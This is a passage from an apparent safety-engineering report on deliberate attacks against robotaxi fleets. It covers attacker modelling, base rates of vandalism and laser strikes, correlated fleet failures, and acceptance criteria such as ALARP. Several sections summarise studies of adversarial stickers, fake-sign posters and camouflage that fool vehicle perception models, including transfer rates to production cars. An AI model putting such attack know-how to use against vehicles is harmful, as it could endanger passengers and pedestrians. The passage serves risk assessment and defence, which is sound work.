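Their worked example is about whether to put undercover marshals on all US flights. The defender believes that any threat comes from one of two classes of terrorist, with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. In 10,000 simulated decisions for each class, the first chose to attempt a hijacking 84 percent of the time and the second 39 percent. The weighted average gives a 75 percent probability of an attempt. On the defender's scale of 0 to 100, using marshals then has an expected value of 74.0 and not using them 45.9. All the inputs are invented, but with the same values for the outcomes, marshals remain the better choice as long as the probability of an attempt is above about 31 percent.

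The method requires a lot of judgement. The defender has to supply distributions for what the attacker wants, how likely the attacker thinks each attack is to succeed, and what the attacker expects the defender to do. The last depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects the attacker to do, and so on indefinitely. Rios and Rios Insua stop when they have no more information to use, insert a distribution that favours no particular answer, and check whether the recommendation depends on it. An assessor can examine these assumptions one by one, which is harder to do with the assumptions behind a single expert's guess that an attack has a 10 percent chance. But a robotaxi company may have no idea whether its most likely attacker is a bored teenager, an extortionist or a hostile state, and the simulation cannot supply that knowledge.

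Brown and Cox prefer robust optimization, which does not require the defender to settle on one probability. The defender lists the uncertainty set, which is every attack probability consistent with what they know, and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the table above, the worst-case expected loss is 612,000 deaths for guarding A, 342,000 for guarding B and 144,000 for guarding both lightly, so the defender should guard both lightly, whatever the attacker can research.

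This method needs the losses for each pair of defence and attack, as before, and the uncertainty set. Drawing up the set is manageable for deciding how to divide a budget between cameras and lidar, because the shares of attacks on each must add up to 100 percent. It is much harder for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable. If the set ranges from no attacks to one a day, the worst case is one a day, and no fleet would pass. The developer has to cap the number of attacks and justify that cap to the assessor.

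### Whether assessors could agree on the number

Estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism are a discouraging precedent for putting a probability on an attacker's decision. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, compared published estimates of the chance of an attack in a given year. Two political scientists, John Mueller and Graham Allison, differed by nine orders of magnitude. Mueller's estimate was one in three billion, and Allison's was more than one in two. Even if Allison's figure covered a decade, the gap would still be more than eight orders of magnitude.

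Downes and Hobbs blame a lack of relevant data. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that people know too little about it to give it a meaningful probability. Analysts can still state a degree of belief, but the only formal requirement is that their probabilities be consistent with one another, for example that those of all possible outcomes add up to 100 percent. Mueller and Allison can both meet that requirement. Breaking the problem into steps does not remove the difficulty. Matthew Bunn used an event tree to arrive at a 29 percent chance of nuclear terrorism within ten years. For one step, he put the chance that terrorists would succeed in buying nuclear material on the black market at 20 percent. The precedents were Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which had both tried and failed.

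Nuclear terrorism is an extreme case because it has never happened on a large scale. Downes and Hobbs accept that there is enough data on conventional terrorism to support numerical forecasts, and people interfere with road traffic and aircraft often enough to leave records. But attackers still adapt, however much data there is. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, for example, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassinations instead, and the overall benefit was close to zero. A forecast based on past hijackings would have been too high once the detectors were installed, and would not have predicted the rise in other attacks.

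Two assessors of a robotaxi fleet could reach opposite verdicts even if their estimates of attack frequency differed by much less than nine orders of magnitude. In the example at the start of this section, an attack kills one person on average (a 50 percent chance of two deaths). An assessor who expects one attack in a thousand years adds 0.001 deaths a year, which is negligible next to the criterion of 1.25. One who expects two attacks a year adds 2 deaths a year, and the fleet fails even without counting ordinary crashes. A year without attacks would be some evidence against the second assessor, who would have given it a probability of only e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14 percent, but that evidence would arrive only after the decision to deploy.

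Downes and Hobbs would keep the models but use them to find where analysts disagree. The two robotaxi assessors agree about what an attack would do and disagree only about how often people will attempt one, so more vehicle testing could not resolve their disagreement.

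## How often people deliberately interfere with road traffic and aircraft

Base rates could help narrow the gap between those two assessors. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened before, per mile, flight or year. Anyone can steal the road signs that drivers rely on or spoil a pilot's view with a laser pointer, and robotaxis have been on public streets long enough to attract vandals. An assessor could count how often people have done these things and how often someone was harmed.

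### Road crime and laser strikes

Section 315b of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence to endanger people or valuable property by damaging road installations or vehicles, putting obstacles on the road, or interfering in a similarly dangerous way. This can cover dropping a stone from a bridge and might cover altering a sign. The German police statistics exclude most traffic offences but include this one, according to *Polizeiliche Kriminalstatistik Deutschland 2024*. They also include attempts, and they record an offence only when the police hand the case to prosecutors. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 similarly makes it an offence to put things on a road or interfere with vehicles or traffic signs where the danger would be obvious.

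Case totals under such laws are a poor measure of how often people try to mislead drivers. German courts also apply section 315b to some drivers who use their own car as a weapon, so the total for that section includes very different acts. Neither offence requires a crash, so readers cannot tell from the totals how many cases hurt anyone.

Aviation has a more specific count, of lasers aimed at cockpits. These are a fairly close parallel to attacks on a vehicle's camera, because the light reaches the pilot's eyes from a distance and can dazzle or briefly blind them. US pilots reported 9,457 laser strikes in 2022 and a record 13,304 in 2023, according to AVweb's *FAA*. The Federal Aviation Administration reported 12,840 for 2024 in *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Continue to be Dangerously High* (2025) and 10,994 for 2025 in *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). If US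 controllers handle roughly 16 million flights a year, the latest figure is about 690 strikes per million flights, or one in 1,500.

Very few of these strikes injure anyone. The FAA's count of pilot injuries reported since 2010 rose from 328 in March 2025 to 337 in February 2026. Nine new injuries against 10,994 strikes is about one in 1,200, and the FAA's announcement for 2025 mentions no crash. This injury rate probably does not apply to cars. A dazzled pilot can look away and often has a co-pilot and some spare altitude, while a car that stops detecting a pedestrian in town may have only a second or two to react.

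Aircraft also lose satellite navigation when someone jams the signal, and they can calculate a false position when someone spoofs it by transmitting a counterfeit. Spoofing is technically closer to a perception attack than shining a laser pointer at an aircraft is. But much of the interference occurs near war zones, where armed forces use it to stop drones and missiles and it also affects airliners, so its frequency depends more on where there is a war than on how many people want to mislead an airliner.

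### What people have done to robotaxis

People attacked self-driving cars even before driverless service opened to the public. In Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was testing its vans, police documented more than 20 incidents in two years, including slashed tyres and thrown rocks (KGOU's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019)). Later incidents have been more destructive. A crowd in San Francisco burned an empty Waymo in February 2024, and demonstrators in Los Angeles set fire to five in June 2025, according to Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of press reports. Fortune (2025) reported that no Waymo riders or employees were harmed in Los Angeles.

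Other people have exploited the cars' caution. In January 2026 a man spent about six minutes attacking a Waymo in San Francisco with three people inside. The car did not move because he was standing next to it, and Waymo's support staff would not direct it away while he was there (The Star, *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, 2026). In May two vandals shattered the windscreen of another immobilised car in front of its passenger, who was stuck inside for about ten minutes (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). Others seem to want only to see what happens, such as people who jump in front of robotaxis to test them (Herger, *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, 2026).

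Traffic cones are the most popular tool for interfering with robotaxis. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video encouraging people to stop robotaxis by putting cones on their bonnets (Fortune (2024)). Two years later, prosecutors alleged that a man had dived onto a Waymo and put a cone over its sensors (San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025)). In Denver, a man has been stopping Waymos with his own car, surrounding them with cones and throwing eggs at them. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police attribute about 30 incidents to him since the service opened there in September 2026.

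Most of these incidents are not perception attacks, because the vehicle perceived its surroundings correctly, as when a car stops for a man standing in front of it. Covering the sensors is a perception attack, because it changes the signals that reach them. Hoodline mentions a man who immobilised a car this way in 2024 with passengers inside, so crude perception attacks on robotaxis in public service have happened outside research. The Denver cones are a borderline case, because the car correctly recognises the cones but wrongly treats the road as closed.

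None of the incidents described here involved a computed patch, a counterfeit sign, a projected image or a laser aimed at a lidar. Even a technically minded San Francisco prankster, who got 50 Waymos sent to the same street, did it through the ordering system (Fortune, 2026). But press coverage is weak evidence that nobody has tried anything subtler, because a car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there may look like it has an ordinary software fault and is less likely to make the news than a burning car.

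### Rates per mile and per flight

Calculating a rate for robotaxis requires knowing how far they drive. US operators must report crashes to the federal regulator but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo reports 82.4 million driverless miles in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles up to June 2026. It has not yet published a figure for Denver, so the Denver row below uses the whole fleet's mileage over 12 weeks, based on the 4 million miles a week that Stumpf reports. An asterisk marks an estimate.

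| Interference | Reports | Exposure | Rate | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser strikes on US aircraft, 2025 | 10,994 | 16 million flights* | 690 per million flights* | About 9 pilot injuries* |
| Vandalism of Waymos charged in San Francisco, 2024 and 2025 | 21 | 82.4 million miles | At least 250 per billion miles* | Damaged cars, one with a passenger inside |
| Waymos burned in Los Angeles, June 2025 | 5 | 67.1 million miles | At least 75 per billion miles* | Five cars; no riders or employees hurt |
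| Cones and eggs, Denver, September to November 2026 | About 30 | 48 million miles* | 600 per billion miles* | About $2,000 in costs |

The San Francisco figure combines the four incidents in the 2025 case with 17 counts of vandalism against another man, who pleaded not guilty (San Francisco District Attorney (2024)). It is a minimum because it includes only incidents that led to charges in those two cases. The Denver figure is 600 incidents per billion miles, all caused by one man with a Toyota and eggs. It is an average over Waymo's entire fleet, so the rate in Denver itself must be far higher.

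### Putting a rate into a safety case

Suppose attacks of some kind occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The number of attacks in n miles then has a Poisson distribution with mean λn, and the probability of k or fewer attacks is

P(K ≤ k) = Σ<sub>i=0..k</sub> e<sup>−λn</sup>(λn)<sup>i</sup> / i!

The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the λ that makes this probability 5 percent. For zero attacks, λn is about 3.0, which is the rule of three again. For one, two and three attacks, λn is about 4.7, 6.3 and 7.8. Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals for its crash rates, so the method is familiar in the industry.

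For a safety case, the developer would have to define the attack narrowly, for example as an attempt to cause a crash by deceiving the vehicle's perception. If none of Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles included such an attempt, the upper bound on the rate is 3 divided by 271.3 million, or about 11 attempts per billion miles. At a quarter of a billion miles a year, the hypothetical robotaxi fleet could face up to 2.8 attempts a year. If each attempt killed one person, as in the earlier example, that would be more than twice the operator's criterion of 1.25 deaths a year from all causes.

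So even if no one had attempted an attack in all the miles Waymo has driven, the record would still be too short for this argument. To limit deaths from attacks to a tenth of the criterion, the developer would need an upper bound of 0.5 attempts per billion miles, which requires 6 billion miles without an attempt. At its present pace, Waymo would reach that total in about 27 years. The developer could make the argument with fewer miles by showing that most attempts kill no one, but that would require evidence about the vehicle's defences, which the base rate of attempts does not provide.

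The same record helps settle the dispute between the two assessors. One expected two attacks a year on the fleet, or 8 per billion miles. At that rate, the probability of no attacks in 271.3 million miles is e<sup>−2.17</sup>, or about 11 percent. The other expected one attack in a thousand years, which makes a record with no attacks almost certain. The record therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about nine in favour of the lower rate. This is useful evidence, but it would not force the first assessor to change their estimate, and it depends entirely on the assumptions behind the formula.

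### Whether attacks occur independently at a constant rate

Pilots report so many laser strikes that the counts are a good test of whether the rate is constant. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but the yearly counts from 2022 to 2025 have a mean of about 11,650 and a variance about 270 times as large. An analyst who calculated a 95 percent upper bound from the 2022 count would have got about 9,600 strikes a year, but pilots reported 13,304 in 2023. The formula accounts only for random scatter around a fixed rate, and nearly all of the uncertainty here came from changes in the rate.

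Robotaxi attacks also come in clusters. The San Francisco charges cover 21 incidents but only two men, one accused of 17 and the other of four. If the incidents were independent, the Poisson standard error would be √21, or about 4.6. If attackers turn up independently and each then strikes repeatedly, the standard error is √(17² + 4²), or about 17.5, which is nearly as large as the count. An attack rate estimated from two attackers is therefore very uncertain.

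Miles may also be the wrong denominator. The man in Denver would probably throw about as many eggs if Waymo doubled its fleet there, since he can only be in one place at a time. More driving in Phoenix, where Waymo has logged 92.1 million miles, would lower the company's overall rate of attacks per mile without making San Francisco any safer. A rate per city or per year might predict attacks better, but it would be based on only five cities and a few years instead of hundreds of millions of miles.

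### Attacks that nobody counts

Reports of deliberate interference are systematically incomplete. San Francisco police classified the May 2026 attack only as "malicious mischief", so someone searching their records for attacks on automated vehicles could easily miss it. In Denver, a spokesman said the authorities saw no crime because there had been no damage (Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). On that view, some 30 incidents would not appear in the crime figures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, groups similar cases under the first one, so the number of entries does not equal the number of attacks.

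Waymo described harassment of riders as "extremely rare" in 2024 (Anchorage Daily News (2024)) and the January 2026 attack as a "rare occurrence". It may well be right, but its public safety data cover crashes, so an assessor cannot use them to check either claim.

Unreported attacks would matter less if we knew their share. If observers recognise only a fraction r of attacks, an empty record over n miles gives an upper bound on the attack rate of 3/(rn) instead of 3/n. When r is 10 percent, the bound rises from 11 attempts per billion miles to 110. A bright laser is hard for pilots to miss, and the FAA credits them with a strong reporting culture. A robotaxi has no driver to notice a strange sign, and a failed attack on its perception may leave only a moment of hard braking in a log file, so r could be very low for such attacks. It should be higher for fatal attacks, because investigators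 examine the vehicle's recordings and the scene, although someone would still have to recognise a few stickers as the cause.

### Imitation and easier targets

Attacks can also inspire further attacks. The cone is the clearest case, because activists published the method in 2023 and others were still using it in 2026. This does not prove imitation, since the man in Denver may have thought of it himself, but the video could have made the idea easier to find.

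If each attack inspires m others on average, and each of those inspires m more, one spontaneous attack leads to 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) attacks in total, as long as m is below 1. With m at 0.5 the total is 2, and with m at 0.9 it is 10. If m is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something stops the attacks, such as arrests or a software update. A record with no attacks contains no information about m, because there has been nothing to imitate. A developer could accurately estimate the rate of spontaneous attacks and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the number of attacks in the year after the first success.

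Defences also change how often each kind of attack happens, because making one kind harder can push people towards another, as with the metal detectors at airports. Anyone who wants to stop a robotaxi can now use a cone, which costs a few dollars and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Cones work well, which may be part of why the record contains no attacks with computed patches. If Waymo taught its cars to drive around a suspicious ring of cones, some of these people would give up and others would look for another method, so the past rate of patch attacks would be a poor guide to the future rate.

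### Motives towards driverless cars

Records from ordinary roads and aviation are also limited because people may treat a driverless car differently from one with a driver. Sensible people don't jump in front of a human driver to see whether the car stops, but people do this to robotaxis because they expect the car to stop. A forecast based on human traffic would therefore have been far too low for this kind of interference.

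Robotaxis also attract grievances that ordinary cars don't. Hoodline cites a Pew survey in which about 85 percent of people expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs. The man in Denver used a car belonging to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride-hailing service, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026), but his motive is unknown. Such grievances could grow as fleets expand or fade as people get used to the cars, and the twenty incidents in Chandler before 2019 don't indicate which will happen.

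People can be angry at a company without wanting to kill its passengers, though. The people who burned the cars in Los Angeles damaged property, and the eggs in Denver cost Waymo about $2,000. The absence of a driver may make little difference to attacks intended to kill, because the intended victims are passengers or pedestrians, as with any other car.

### How much the small number of attacks proves

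The best argument for using base rates is that many people have had the opportunity to attack and hardly anyone has taken it. Robotaxis drive unguarded on predictable streets among millions of people, and Waymo alone completed 15 million trips in 2025. Researchers have been publishing ways to deceive sensors for years, so an attacker would not have to invent one. If one person in a million wanted to crash a robotaxi this way and was able to, a service area of 10 million people would contain ten such attackers, and it would be surprising if none had left a trace. An assessor who plans for daily attempts would have to explain why so few have been seen.

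The cars' cameras may help to explain the low numbers. Hoodline reports that one rider whose car was attacked in Los Angeles found it reassuring that the cameras were recording. Anyone who tampers with a sign at a junction full of robotaxis is likely to appear on several recordings. The cameras should remain a deterrent as long as operators hand over the footage. After the May attack in San Francisco, Waymo refused to give the footage to the passenger, and police could not seek a warrant unless the company wanted to press charges.

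This argument is persuasive about the present. A low rate of attack can mean that few people want to attack, that few know how, or that they would gain little by it, and counting past attacks cannot separate these explanations. The number of people who want to attack probably changes slowly. The number who know how could rise within a week if someone released software that computes a working patch for a popular vehicle and prints it at the right size. What attackers would gain depends on how many robotaxis there are and who rides in them, and Waymo was planning to enter more than 20 new cities in 2026.

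A developer could still use the rate by limiting how long the claim lasts. The safety case might state that attempts to cause a crash by deceiving perception occur fewer than 11 times per billion miles, and that the claim lapses as soon as anyone documents a successful attempt on any fleet. An assessor could check the count and the mileage, and would know when to stop relying on them. Once the claim lapsed, the operator would need to react very quickly, because one person can attack many times in a short period. In Denver, one man carried out about 30 attacks with eggs within three months of the service opening.

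## When one attack works on a whole fleet

The man in Denver had to be there each time he stopped a car, but someone with a pattern that fools a robotaxi's cameras could put it up at many junctions or post it online for others to print. Robotaxis on the same software release run the same neural network with the same numerical settings, so they produce the same output when they receive the same image. An attacker therefore has to develop a pattern only once, on one car, to use it against all of them.

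A pattern that fools one moving car will probably fool the next one too. Differences in light, angle and dirt on the lens mean that no two cars receive the same image, but a pattern has to survive such changes to fool even one moving car. The result is a correlated failure, in which many vehicles fail from one shared cause.

A transferable attack works on models other than the one the attacker built it against. Attackers need transfer to reach another maker's cars or to attack software they cannot copy, but not to get from one car to the next within a fleet. If attacks transfer badly between makers, other makers' cars are protected, but the fleet whose software the attacker has already beaten is not.

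### The same average from single deaths or one disaster

The hypothetical fleet of 5,000 robotaxis meets its criterion with 1.25 deaths a year, or one per 200 million miles. The same rate could result from single deaths in unrelated crashes or from one event every 80 years, on average, that kills 100 people. Such an event might involve 100 cars, or 2 percent of the fleet, each killing one person on the same morning.

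If events that each kill k people occur independently at a constant rate of r a year, the mean number of deaths a year is rk and the variance is rk². Single deaths at a rate of 1.25 a year give a variance of 1.25 × 1² = 1.25. Disasters that kill 100 people and occur on average once every 80 years have the same mean, but their variance is (1/80) × 100² = 125. The standard deviation is 1.1 deaths a year for single deaths and 11.2 for the disasters.

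Correlation between the cars has the same effect. If each of N cars has a probability q of causing a death in a year, and any two cars have a correlation of ρ, then

variance = Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 5,000 cars and q = 0.00025, a correlation of only 0.02 makes the variance about 100 times as large. An analyst who compared the cars two at a time could easily dismiss a correlation that small.

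Reliability engineers often describe shared causes of failure with the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part, βλ, from causes that disable every component of that kind at once. Suppose a plant has two pumps, and each fails on average once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million demands. If β is 5 percent, shared causes alone disable both pumps once in 20,000 demands, 50 times as often.

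If the model were applied literally to the fleet, every shared cause would strike all 5,000 cars, although many of them would never pass an altered sign. In a milder version, each shared cause kills 100 people, and β is the share of expected deaths from such causes. The variance of the number of deaths is then 1.25 × (1 + 99β).

| Share of deaths from shared causes (β) | Single deaths per year | Average time between 100-death events | Standard deviation of yearly deaths | Probability of no deaths in ten years |
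|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | No such events | 1.1 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 10% | 1.125 | 800 years | 3.7 | 1 in 78,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 80 years | 11.2 | 88% |

The expected number of deaths is 1.25 a year in every row. Ten years without a death would practically rule out the first two rows, but would be likely in the third. By the rule of three, the operator would need 240 years, or 60 billion miles, without a disaster to show that disasters happen less than once in 80 years.

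Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, or by scoring how well a design separates its components. Neither method suits an attack on identical software, where β is probably close to 1 because whatever fools one car also fools the others. The model also uses the total failure rate λ, which for attacks depends on how often people attempt them.

### Curves of frequency against number of deaths

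A frequency–fatality curve, or F–N curve, shows how deaths cluster in single events, which an average does not. For each n, it plots F(n), the yearly frequency of events that kill at least n people. For the fleet with single deaths, F(1) is 1.25 and F(2) is zero. For the fleet with disasters, F(n) is 0.0125 for every n from 1 to 100. Summing F(n) over all n gives the expected deaths per year, which is 1.25 for both fleets.

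A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph. If the limit is 2/n events a year, it allows 0.02 events at n = 100, and the fleet with disasters passes. If the limit is 2/n², it allows only 0.0002, and that fleet's rate is more than 60 times the limit. Even the fleet in the middle row of the table, with 0.00125 disasters a year, has six times the allowed rate. The fleet with single deaths passes under both limits.

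The steeper limit treats 100 deaths in one event as worse than 100 separate deaths. One reason is that a society may find a disaster harder to cope with. The curve is useful even to an assessor who doesn't accept this, because it shows a risk that decades of driving would probably not reveal.

For attacks, the height of the curve is still a guess about what people will do. The curve ends at the largest number of people one attack could kill, which depends more on things an assessor can examine, such as how many cars run the same software release and how quickly the operator can stop them.

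### Robotaxis that stopped together

Shared causes have already stopped many robotaxis at once without any attacker. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and Fortune described Waymos stopping at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the junction. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks for confirmation first. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. However, in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law-school centre for internet policy, Waymo said that so many cars asked for confirmation at the same time that a backlog delayed the responses. Some robotaxis then blocked others. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly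 to the scale of the power cut.

A confirmation request is harmless when only one car makes it. The backlog depended on how many cars made requests at once, so nobody could have predicted it from the average number of requests per mile.

A larger case followed in China, where at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). In San Francisco, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Waymo paused its service there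 again in November, when a storm left several cars unable to get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

These cases are good evidence that robotaxis do not fail independently. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because the cars mostly stopped, and an attacker who wanted to kill would try to keep them moving.

### Four production cars and 30 attacks

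How far an attack spreads beyond one fleet depends on whether it transfers to other systems. Most evidence on transfer comes from research models, but Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling US brands. They tried three published attacks that use stickers to hide a road sign from a camera. They could not see the cars' software, so they built each attack against two public detection models and checked whether it worked on the cars.

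Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, with one car recognising both. These five pairs of car and sign, with the three methods and two source models, gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would have needed it.

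| Method | Success on other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP<sub>2</sub> | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect. Both successful attacks targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition and worked in all three runs. The method with the best published record never worked, although it had fooled a commercial car in its original paper.

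This is the best evidence that published attacks often fail on real products, but three runs are not many. An attack that works 63 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of failing three times in a row, if the runs are independent. Wang and colleagues reply that each drive gave the car several chances to detect the sign and that the results never varied between runs, so a few more runs would probably have changed little. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure covers all sales of five brands, and they tested cars from only four.

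The average of 6.67 percent would mislead the operator of a fleet, because each combination worked either in every run or in none. If every car in the fleet were the vulnerable model, two of the six attacks on stop signs would have worked in every run and the other four in none. An attacker could rent one such car for an afternoon, find out which two work, and use only those.

### Why hiding a sign can be harder than faking one

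The low success rate may be partly because the cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute and cleared it only after passing the spot.

Suppose the car can memorise a sign in any of m periods during its approach, and an attack succeeds in each period with probability x, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed in every period, which has probability x<sup>m</sup>. To fake a sign, it must succeed in at least one period, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)<sup>m</sup>. If x is 50 percent and m is 5, hiding works 3 percent of the time and faking works 97 percent of the time. An attack that fools the detector in half of all frames could therefore be almost useless for hiding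 signs but almost certain to work for faking them.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements on research detectors. On models it was not built against, the SIB method hid a stop sign 12.4 percent of the time and faked one 64.2 percent of the time. They did not test false signs on the four cars.

The formulas assume that the periods are independent. If a sticker worked either throughout the approach or not at all, both probabilities would equal x and memory would make no difference. Memory also cannot explain why the one car that forgot signs immediately resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition. The slow driving made hiding the sign harder than it would be in traffic, because the car had more chances to notice it. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

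### Newer attacks and how well they transfer

A later false-sign attack worked much more often on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested printed posters that most people did not take for real signs. Two cars from leading brands displayed the false sign in 97 percent of drives, with ten drives per scenario on a sunny afternoon. A false stop sign worked 64 to 100 percent of the time on six research detectors that were not used to build the attack.

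This agrees with the prediction that signs are easier to fake than to hide. But the method was also newer and the cars were different, and both may have contributed to the gap between 97 and 6.67 percent. The researchers judged success by the dashboard display, which does not prove that either car would have braked. In a simulator, a vehicle did stop for the false stop sign in all ten runs.

Transfer now extends beyond signs and single cameras. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (October 2026), Lyu, Zhou and colleagues covered a full-size Audi with a printed camouflage. They photographed the car from a six-camera platform at various distances and angles, collecting 150 samples each with no camouflage, an older camouflage and the new one. They counted how many detections of the plain car disappeared with each camouflage.

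| Research model | Older camouflage | New camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to build the new camouflage) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The new camouflage averaged 51.18 percent on the three models it was not built against, slightly more than on the one it was. All four are research models, and none was controlling a car. A tracker like the one in Salay and colleagues' case study, which drops a car only after nine missed frames in a row, would also weaken the attack. If each frame had an independent 51 percent chance of being missed, a given run of nine frames would be missed entirely about once in 400 times. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, as with any unusual-looking car.

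The four models also share a design that combines the camera images into a top-down map of the surroundings. Attacks seem to transfer much less between designs that share little. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested small digital disturbances to the camera images on four planners that choose a path directly from sensor data. Disturbances built against one planner had almost no effect on planners from a different family. Within a family, where the planners use the same image-processing network, one attack lowered a second planner's driving score from 0.86 to 0.78 and raised its collision rate from 6.3 to 10.1 percent. (The study's success rates of 100 percent are less informative, because they count any drop in the score.) *UniAda* (2026) also found weak transfer between two driving models for all three attack methods it compared.

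Updating the software may not help much if the new release resembles the old one. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested patches built against one driving model on a related model with some different components. The patches scored 100 percent on one of two measures of success, and did about as well on the other as when the attacker knew the victim's exact settings. The paper also tested a retrained version of the related model and concluded that the patches transfer. A safety claim that expires with each release would therefore be too optimistic if it assumed that old attacks stop working when the software changes.

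### Running different software on different cars

One remedy is software diversity, such as running a different perception system on each half of the hypothetical fleet. An attack that does not transfer between the two systems would then reach 2,500 cars instead of 5,000, and a disaster that would have killed 100 people would kill about 50.

Whether splitting the fleet between two versions reduces the average number of deaths depends on the attackers. If each version is successfully attacked every 80 years, the fleet has a 50-death disaster every 40 years. The average stays at 1.25 deaths a year, but the variance falls from 125 to 62.5. If the number of attackers is fixed and each has time to beat only one version, disasters stay at one every 80 years and the average falls to 0.625 deaths a year. If an attack that beats one version always beats the other, the operator gains nothing from the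 split.

Using two different systems across a fleet is expensive because the operator has to develop, test and maintain both. Evidence for one also doesn't automatically apply to the other. The hypothetical fleet would drive the RAND study's 275 million miles in 1.1 years with one version, but would need 2.2 years to drive that far with each of two versions.

The second system may also be worse at ordinary driving. Suppose the best system would cause 1.25 deaths a year in ordinary driving if it ran on every car, and the alternative would cause 20 percent more. Running the alternative on half the cars would add 0.125 deaths a year. If diversity saves 50 lives in each disaster, it saves lives overall only if disasters would otherwise happen more often than once every 400 years. Nobody can estimate the frequency of attacks well enough to know whether they would.

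Retraining the same design separately for each half of the fleet is cheaper, but the results in *Beyond Crash* and within the planner family in *Off the Rails* suggest that it may provide little protection. Diversity probably works best between systems that share few components, but these are also the most expensive to build. It also doesn't protect against failures in other things the cars share. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, cars with different perception systems could still have ended up in the same backlog if they relied on the same support staff.

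Before deployment, an assessor can at least check a claim of diversity by having a skilled team build attacks against one version and try them on the other. The claim would have to name the attack methods, set a maximum rate at which attacks transfer, and lapse when either version changes or someone publishes an attack that works on both. The team should also try to build attacks against both versions at once, because an attacker who knows the fleet is mixed would do the same.

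## Applying ALARP, GAMAB and positive risk balance to deliberate attacks

The acceptance criterion determines whether a robotaxi fleet operator should have to pay for a second perception system or any other defence. Regulators and engineers developed ALARP, GAMAB and positive risk balance for accidents. An assessor can include deliberate attacks in all three, but only with figures that accident records do not contain.

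### ALARP and the break-even frequency of attacks

ALARP comes from British law on safety at work. In 1949 the Court of Appeal ruled on the case of a miner named Edwards, who died when an underground road collapsed. It held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made "so far as is reasonably practicable" the general standard. In practice the rule applies only to risks below an upper limit, and regulators do not accept a risk above that limit, however much it would cost to reduce.

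In numbers, the operator must adopt a countermeasure if

C ≤ D × V × n × f,

where C is its yearly cost, V the value of preventing one death, n the number of deaths it averts per attack and f the number of attacks a year. D is the disproportion factor, which is how many times larger than the benefit a cost may be before it counts as grossly disproportionate. The break-even frequency, above which ALARP requires the countermeasure, is therefore C/(D × V × n).

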